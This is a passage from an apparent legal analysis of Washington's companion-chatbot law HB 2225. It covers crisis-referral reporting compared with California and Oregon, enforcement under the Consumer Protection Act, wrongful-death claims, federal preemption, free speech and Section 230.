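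Oregon originally planned a similar system. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's summary of the first version describes reports to the Oregon Health Authority, which would have published its own summary. An amendment removed the agency's role, and operators must now post the annual report on a public website themselves.

| | Washington | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the count | Operator, on its website and in its app | Office of Suicide Prevention | Operator, on a public website |
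| When the first count is due | Unclear | After 1 July 2027 | By 31 December 2027 |
| Year the first count covers | 2026 or 2027 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Limits on what it may contain | None stated | Only the listed information, and nothing personal | Nothing that identifies an individual |

California's timetable is the most sensible of the three because its first report covers a full year in which the duty to refer users was in force. Oregon's law takes effect in 2027, but its first report covers 2026. That report counts only referrals "under subsection (3)", which did not apply in 2026, so an operator could argue that the correct number is zero. Oregon's figure for 2027 may not appear until 31 December 2028. Washington could have avoided its own uncertainty by stating a start date. A separate bill before its legislature did so, proposing annual reports to a state department from 1 July 2027.

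HB 2225 doesn't require a separate annual report, but the public still gets the same basic number, the count of referrals. Gluck's conclusion that Washington has no reporting requirement comparable to California's or Oregon's is therefore right only about the form. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, another law firm's guide, groups Washington with Oregon as the two states that require online publication instead of a report to an agency, which California requires.

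California's system puts the figures in one place, where a researcher can compare them and notice which companies are missing. But the report may include "only" the information that the statute lists, so an operator can't explain a high count there by adding how many users or false alarms it had. It would have to publish those numbers elsewhere, while Washington's operators can put them beside the count.

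None of the three laws requires anyone to verify the number of referrals. California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, adds independent audits, but they concern the new rules for children. The law leaves the referral report unchanged and makes an audit report confidential once the attorney general receives it.

### What operators have already published

Anthropic's published protocol is too general to show how the company's safeguards work. Readers have to consult its other posts to learn about the classifier and helpline banner in the Claude app. Under HB 2225, a description of both belongs with the protocol, because the operator must disclose the safeguards it uses to detect and respond to risk.

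OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users are at risk in a given week. This share is more informative than a raw total because readers can apply it to a service of any size, but it measures distress rather than referrals. The company's count of the times ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help is closer to a count of referrals, though it covers one user and comes from the company's own defence.

The audit of Ash, the mental health chatbot, is the best model for a useful disclosure. It reported how many conversations were sampled, roughly how many showed possible risk, and how many users should have received crisis resources but did not. An operator that published those three figures each year would disclose far more than section 5(3) requires.

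### Whether publicity improves behaviour

Supporters of publication can argue that it lets outsiders test a company's promises. If a protocol states that a banner appears after any mention of suicide, a journalist or parent can type such a message and see whether it does. A company that must publish a count also has to keep records. BakerHostetler advises operators to start building systems to collect the data now. A company that logs its referrals can notice when they suddenly fall after a software update. The raw count is best used to compare one service with itself over time, provided that the operator doesn't change its counting method and also reports how many users it has.

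The objection is that a raw count can reward an operator for doing worse. A headline about thousands of suicide alerts would embarrass a company even if its detector was excellent, and the company could shrink the number by raising its detection threshold. In the table, the detector that misses half the people at risk has the lowest count, so it looks best to a reader who assumes that fewer alerts mean a safer product. A company that wanted to seem vigilant could instead inflate its count by showing a hotline number to anyone who mentioned death.

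This objection is strong against using the count to rank companies, but it doesn't apply to publishing the protocol, which is the more useful half of section 5(3). Publishing the number of users wouldn't solve the problem on its own, since a company that detects fewer cases would also report a lower rate. An estimate of missed cases would help more, because a company that raised its detection threshold would then report fewer referrals but more missed cases.

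## Who can enforce the law, and for what harm

Washington's attorney general and some private plaintiffs can sue an operator that breaks HB 2225. They would sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act (CPA), a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. But the CPA compensates private plaintiffs only for injury to their "business or property", not for death, bodily injury or grief, which the crisis protocol is meant to prevent. A bereaved family would have to seek compensation for those harms through negligence and wrongful-death law.

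Under Section 6 of HB 2225, every violation of the law counts as an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce, and as unfair competition, under Washington's Consumer Protection Act (CPA). The Legislature also declared in that section that the practices the law covers are "matters vitally affecting the public interest". Section 6 has no rules on private lawsuits or sums of money because those are in the CPA.

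### The five elements of a private claim

When the legislature passed the CPA in 1961, only the attorney general could enforce it. Private suits followed about a decade later. The test for them comes from the Washington Supreme Court's *Hangman Ridge Training Stables, Inc. v. Safeco Title Ins. Co* (1986), which requires a plaintiff to prove five things:

1. The defendant committed an unfair or deceptive act or practice.
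2. It did so in trade or commerce.
3. The act affected the public interest.
4. The plaintiff suffered an injury to business or property.
5. The act caused that injury.

Under Section 6, proving a violation of HB 2225 also establishes the first three elements. A violation is easy to prove if the operator has no crisis protocol, but much harder if the operator has a detector that missed one user, because the plaintiff must then show that the operator's methods were not reasonable. The plaintiff must still prove injury and causation separately.

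*Hangman Ridge* shows why the last two elements matter. The owners of a riding stable blamed a title company for a tax bill of about $3,500 that followed a property transfer. The trial judge ruled that the company had automatically violated the CPA by practising law without a licence. He found no injury to the owners but still awarded them about $45,000 in legal fees and other costs. The Supreme Court reversed the award. A user who proved only that a chatbot had no protocol would also win nothing.

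### Injury to "business or property"

In *Ambach v. French* (2009), Teresa Ambach sued her surgeon under the CPA after she developed a serious infection following shoulder surgery. She sought the extra cost of surgery over gentler treatment. The Washington Supreme Court rejected the claim because it could not separate her financial loss from her bodily injury. It quoted one definition of property that covers a man's land, goods and shares, "but not his life or liberty". It also cited earlier rulings that the CPA doesn't cover pain and suffering, medical expenses or lost wages that result from a personal injury.

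The Washington Supreme Court interpreted the phrase again in *Montes v. SPARC Group*, decided on 2 April 2026, nine days after Governor Ferguson signed HB 2225. A shopper had paid $6 for leggings because the seller falsely advertised them as marked down from $12.50. The majority held that she had no CPA injury because the leggings were worth what she paid. It ruled that only economic losses count, and listed personal injury and mental distress among the harms that do not.

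Chief Justice Stephens argued in dissent that an injury to property can be real without being economic. But even she accepted that the CPA doesn't cover personal injury or mental distress. Neither opinion is therefore likely to help a family that sues over a suicide.

A CPA claim is more likely to succeed if it seeks the money spent on the chatbot. In *Williams v. Lifestyle Lift Holding* (2013), a patient bought a facelift advertised as minimally invasive and got a traditional operation instead. The Washington Court of Appeals held that a jury may be able to treat the price of a deceptively sold procedure as a consumer injury even if the procedure also hurt the patient. A subscriber could similarly argue that she paid for a lawful companion chatbot and received one that the operator had no right to offer.

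The operator could respond by citing *Ambach*, where the plaintiff lost partly because her claimed loss was the payment for the surgery that injured her. It could also argue that the missing protocol did not affect the subscription's value. In a case discussed in *Montes*, a buyer whose truck lacked an advertised temperature display lost because the misstatement had no effect on the truck's value. A crisis protocol is more important than a temperature display, but a court might want evidence that customers would pay less for a chatbot without one. The claim would be stronger if the operator had advertised crisis safeguards that did not exist.

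The Washington Supreme Court's *Peoples v. United Servs. Auto. Ass'n* offers some further support. Two drivers alleged that their insurers had wrongly denied benefits for medical treatment. The court accepted this as a CPA injury, departing from federal rulings that had relied on *Ambach*, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act*. Because the drivers had paid for the right to those benefits, someone who pays for a premium plan with promised crisis support could make a similar argument, but a free chatbot's user could not.

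A federal ruling might also give plaintiffs a reason to challenge *Ambach*. In *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn* (2025), the US Supreme Court allowed a truck driver to sue under the federal racketeering law for the loss of his job, even if that loss resulted from a personal injury. The racketeering law also requires injury to "business or property", and in *Montes*, Washington's Supreme Court called federal racketeering cases "particularly persuasive". A plaintiff could therefore argue that wages lost after a suicide attempt should count. Washington trial judges must still follow *Ambach* unless the state's Supreme Court departs from it, and *Horn* would not allow compensation for death or grief.

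A rival company might find it easier to prove injury under the Consumer Protection Act (CPA) than a bereaved family would. Washington courts have accepted lost goodwill and damage to a business's reputation as CPA injuries, and section 6 of HB 2225 makes a violation an unfair method of competition. An operator that paid for a good self-harm detector could try to prove that it lost customers to a competitor that saved money by not having one.

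### A family whose child has died

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl tells a companion chatbot on several evenings in March 2027 that she wants to die. The operator has no crisis protocol, and the chatbot never mentions a crisis line. She dies by suicide. Her parents had paid $10 a month for the app for six months.

The operator has clearly violated section 5, so the parents have the first three elements of a CPA claim. Their only plausible economic injury is the $60 they paid. If a court accepted that as an injury, they could recover the $60, perhaps tripled to $180, plus their legal costs, and get an order against further violations. If the app had been free, they would probably have no CPA claim.

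The parents' claim for the death itself would rest on negligence. They would have to prove that the operator owed their daughter a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her death. Washington's wrongful-death statutes then allow parents to recover for the loss of a child's love and companionship as well as for medical costs. Her estate can bring a related claim for what she suffered before she died.

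HB 2225 would help the parents prove the breach, but not conclusively. Under another Washington statute, RCW 5.40.050, breaking a safety law is usually only evidence of negligence. A few violations, such as drunk driving, automatically count as negligence, but chatbot violations are not among them. A jury could therefore treat the missing protocol as a sign of carelessness and weigh it with the other evidence.

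| What the parents seek | Under the CPA | Through negligence and wrongful-death claims |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for losing their daughter | No | Yes, if they prove negligence and causation |
| Her medical bills | No, under *Ambach* | Yes, on the same condition |
| The $60 subscription | Arguable | Not a usual part of such a claim |
| Legal fees | Yes, if they win | Usually not |
| An order to adopt a protocol | Possible, if the $60 counts as an injury | Unusual |

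Until recently, the operator might have ended the negligence case early by arguing that the girl's own act broke the chain of causation. The Washington Supreme Court made this much harder in *Scott v. Amazon.com* (2026). Four families sued Amazon after relatives aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a chemical bought on its website. They alleged that Amazon knew people were buying it for this purpose, and that its recommendation software had suggested related products to those buyers.

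Amazon relied on a 1930 case in which a man killed himself after a taxi injured him. The court denied his widow compensation because she could not show that he had acted in delirium or on an uncontrollable impulse. In *Scott*, the court held that this rule did not control and that suicide does not automatically excuse a negligent seller. A jury must decide whether the deaths were a foreseeable result of Amazon's conduct. Because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, it assumed that the families' allegations were true. The families still had to prove them.

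The girl's parents would have an advantage that the families in *Scott* lacked, because she told the chatbot directly that she was in danger. The operator might reply that no one at the company knew, and that it had no software looking for such messages. That would be a poor excuse, because HB 2225 required the operator to look for them.

The parents would still have difficulty proving causation, because they would have to persuade a jury that a crisis referral would probably have saved their daughter, and many people in crisis don't use one. They could strengthen their case by showing that the chatbot had also encouraged her or discouraged her from telling them. If the operator had given a clear referral, as OpenAI maintains ChatGPT repeatedly did for Adam Raine, the parents could not use a breach of the referral duty as evidence.

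The parents would also have to decide whether to treat the chatbot as a product. In Washington, a claim that a product caused harm through negligence must proceed under the state's product liability act. In *Scott*, the court applied that act to a physical product, so it didn't have to decide whether conversational software counts as one. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a 14-year-old who had died pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the design of its app. That decision doesn't bind Washington's courts, and the companies settled the case before any appeals court reviewed it.

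### Damages, penalties and the comparison with other states

Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090*, a private plaintiff with a qualifying injury can recover actual damages, meaning the loss they prove, and the costs of the suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee. They can also ask for an injunction, which is a court order to stop the violation. A judge may increase the damages to as much as three times the actual loss, but the increased award may not exceed $25,000. A plaintiff who proves a $5,000 loss could be awarded up to $15,000 in damages.

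Secondary sources disagree about whether Washington's law also provides statutory damages, a fixed sum that a plaintiff can claim without proving how much they lost. Fisher Phillips says violators face them. Mayer Brown lists only injunctions, actual damages and legal fees. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that Oregon goes "even farther" than Washington because Oregon's law does provide them.

Fisher Phillips is wrong on this point. Neither section 6 nor the CPA's section on private suits sets a minimum sum. A judge may choose to triple a plaintiff's proven loss, with the increase capped at $25,000, so a plaintiff who proves no loss gets no increase.

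According to *Montes*, the attorney general doesn't have to prove injury or causation in a Consumer Protection Act case, so the state could sue an operator without a protocol before anyone is hurt. *RCW 19.86.140* sets a civil penalty of up to $7,500 for each violation. It adds $5,000 if the unlawful practice targets or affects people based on characteristics such as age or mental disability, which could apply to an app aimed at teenagers. Violating an injunction carries a further penalty of up to $125,000.

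These sums depend heavily on what counts as one violation, which neither HB 2225 nor the penalty section defines. If an operator ran a chatbot for 1,000 Washington users without a protocol, a court could find a single violation and impose at most $7,500. If it counted one violation per user, the maximum would be $7.5 million, or $12.5 million with the added penalty. The state would keep the penalties, so they would not compensate a family.

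| State | Private lawsuits | Sum for a private plaintiff | Penalties in a state lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Yes, for injury to business or property | Actual damages, which a judge may triple up to $25,000 | Up to $7,500 per violation, plus $5,000 in some cases |
| California | Yes, for an "injury in fact" | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | None set in the chatbot law |
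| Oregon | Yes | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | None set in the chatbot law |
| New York | None in the chatbot law | None | Up to $15,000 per day |

California's rule is more useful than Washington's to someone harmed by a chatbot who hasn't lost money. "Injury in fact" is a broad legal term that can include physical and emotional harm, and the $1,000 minimum means the person doesn't have to prove what that harm is worth in dollars. A Californian who suffered because a free chatbot gave no crisis referral would have a plausible claim under the state's chatbot law, while the same person in Washington would first have to show an economic loss.

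Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, but penalties accrue daily. An operator that went 100 days without a protocol could owe up to $1.5 million, regardless of how many users it had.

### The objection to private suits

Most testimony against Washington's bill concerned individuals' right to sue, according to Government Technology. Some opponents wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. After the bill passed, the Washington Liability Reform Coalition asked Governor Ferguson to veto part of it. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026), the coalition argued that defining the standards through private lawsuits "may create uncertainty for responsible actors". It preferred rules from an agency or coordinated enforcement. Ferguson signed the bill without changes.

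In January, the technology trade group CCIA had objected more broadly to the Senate's version, opposing any CPA enforcement of vague requirements, including civil penalties. The February amendments later removed some of the wording it criticised. The Washington Retail Association worked with the sponsor and the governor's office to keep retailers' routine chatbots out of the bill, then took a neutral position on the final version, according to its *AI bills signed into law as Olympia's focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026).

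The bill's sponsors defended private suits as a way to reach cases the state would not take. Senator Lisa Wellman said parents could act even if their case fell below the attorney general's threshold for litigation. Representative Lisa Callan said it is harder for the office to step in than for an individual. Nick Fielden, an analyst for the attorney general, told senators that people should be able to protect their own rights without waiting for the state. Pincus told the House committee that private suits were especially important because the office's budget was tight.

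The sponsors' argument is sound in principle, but the CPA's injury rule weakens it badly. The parents Wellman had in mind would most likely sue over a death or a suicide attempt, and the CPA doesn't compensate either one. They could sue for negligence, but they could have done that without section 6. If the legislature wanted families to enforce the crisis protocol, it needed to create a separate right to sue for personal injury or to set minimum damages, as California did.

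So the industry's fear is also partly exaggerated. Not every user who missed a notice can sue under the CPA, because each plaintiff needs an economic loss. The more realistic danger is a class action by paying customers. If 50,000 people in Washington had each paid $60 for an app without a protocol, they could together claim $3 million. *Montes*, which began as a proposed class action of this kind, shows how such a case can fail.

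Uncertainty about the law's terms is a better reason for concern. Privacy lawyers Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) warned businesses with consumer-facing AI to make sure they don't trigger the law by accident, given its undefined terms and the right to sue. But removing private suits would not have produced the agency rules the coalition wanted, because HB 2225 doesn't authorise any. Courts would still have defined "reasonable methods" case by case, in lawsuits by the attorney general.

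The governor also could not easily have vetoed private enforcement alone. Washington's governor generally can't strike less than a whole section of a bill, and section 6 supports both public and private enforcement. Vetoing it would have removed the simplest route to enforcement for the attorney general as well as for private plaintiffs. The legislature would have had to rewrite the section to keep only public enforcement.

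### The attorneys general's suits against OpenAI

State officials have sued OpenAI without waiting for companion chatbot laws to take effect. Florida sued in June, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

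The suits show that a state can sue a chatbot company for allegedly misleading the public. The state must then prove what the company claimed and why it was misleading. Once HB 2225 is in force, Washington's attorney general will have a simpler case against an operator with no crisis protocol, because the missing protocol is a violation whatever the company told its customers. The law would help less in a case against a company like OpenAI, which already has detectors and referrals, because the state would have to prove that they were not reasonable.

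### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In 2025, the House of Representatives considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Washington Attorney General Nick Brown joined a bipartisan group of state attorneys general in opposing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would preempt many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so HB 2225 stands unless Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court displaces it. In October 2026, Colorado was still revising its own chatbot rules to take effect the following January, which suggests that its officials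 expected to be able to enforce them.

If Congress adopted the child safety exemption, it would protect only part of HB 2225. The rules on manipulating minors would clearly qualify, but the crisis protocol covers users of every age, so an operator could argue that federal law preempted it for adults. Federal legislation could quickly change which state requirements apply, so an operator should check for it before relying on any of them.

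### Free speech

HB 2225 requires operators to disclose certain information to users and to prevent chatbots from generating certain content. Both requirements can raise First Amendment objections, but they are not equally vulnerable to them.

The AI-status notice is the safest requirement under the First Amendment. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose facts about their own services if the disclosure is uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is not human states a plain fact about the product. A crisis referral is a little different because it advertises someone else's service. The Court relied on a similar distinction in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.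 An operator could cite that case, but a suicide hotline is far less controversial than abortion.

The duty to publish the protocol is more open to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Washington ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to take positions on disputed political subjects. Washington can answer that companies take no political position when they describe a suicide safeguard and count referrals.

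A free-speech challenge to HB 2225 would most likely target its limit on content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. Minnesota's Supreme Court considered a similar limit on human speech in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the case of a man who had urged people online to end their lives. The court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. An operator could argue that Washington can't forbid a chatbot from generating words that a person has a right to say. The state could reply that HB 2225 is a civil law about the safety of a commercial product, that it requires only reasonable measures, and that nobody at the company is expressing a view when a model generates such content.

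That last argument depends on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to hold, so early in the case, that it is. Other courts may disagree, partly because users have a right to receive information as well as to speak. If a court struck down the content limit, section 8 of HB 2225 would keep the rest of the law in force, including the duties to detect risk and refer users.

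### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides, so a social network is usually not liable for a user's post. The defence fits a chatbot poorly, because the operator's own system composes the reply. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates new content might fall outside the protection, though his remark was not a ruling.

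An operator has a stronger Section 230 defence if its users write the characters. If a user creates and shares a character with instructions to praise self-harm, the operator could invoke Section 230 for displaying those instructions, because someone else wrote them. The replies that the operator's model generates from them are harder to blame on the user alone. The defence is weaker still against a claim that the operator had no crisis protocol, because the operator has its own duty to set one up, whoever wrote the character.
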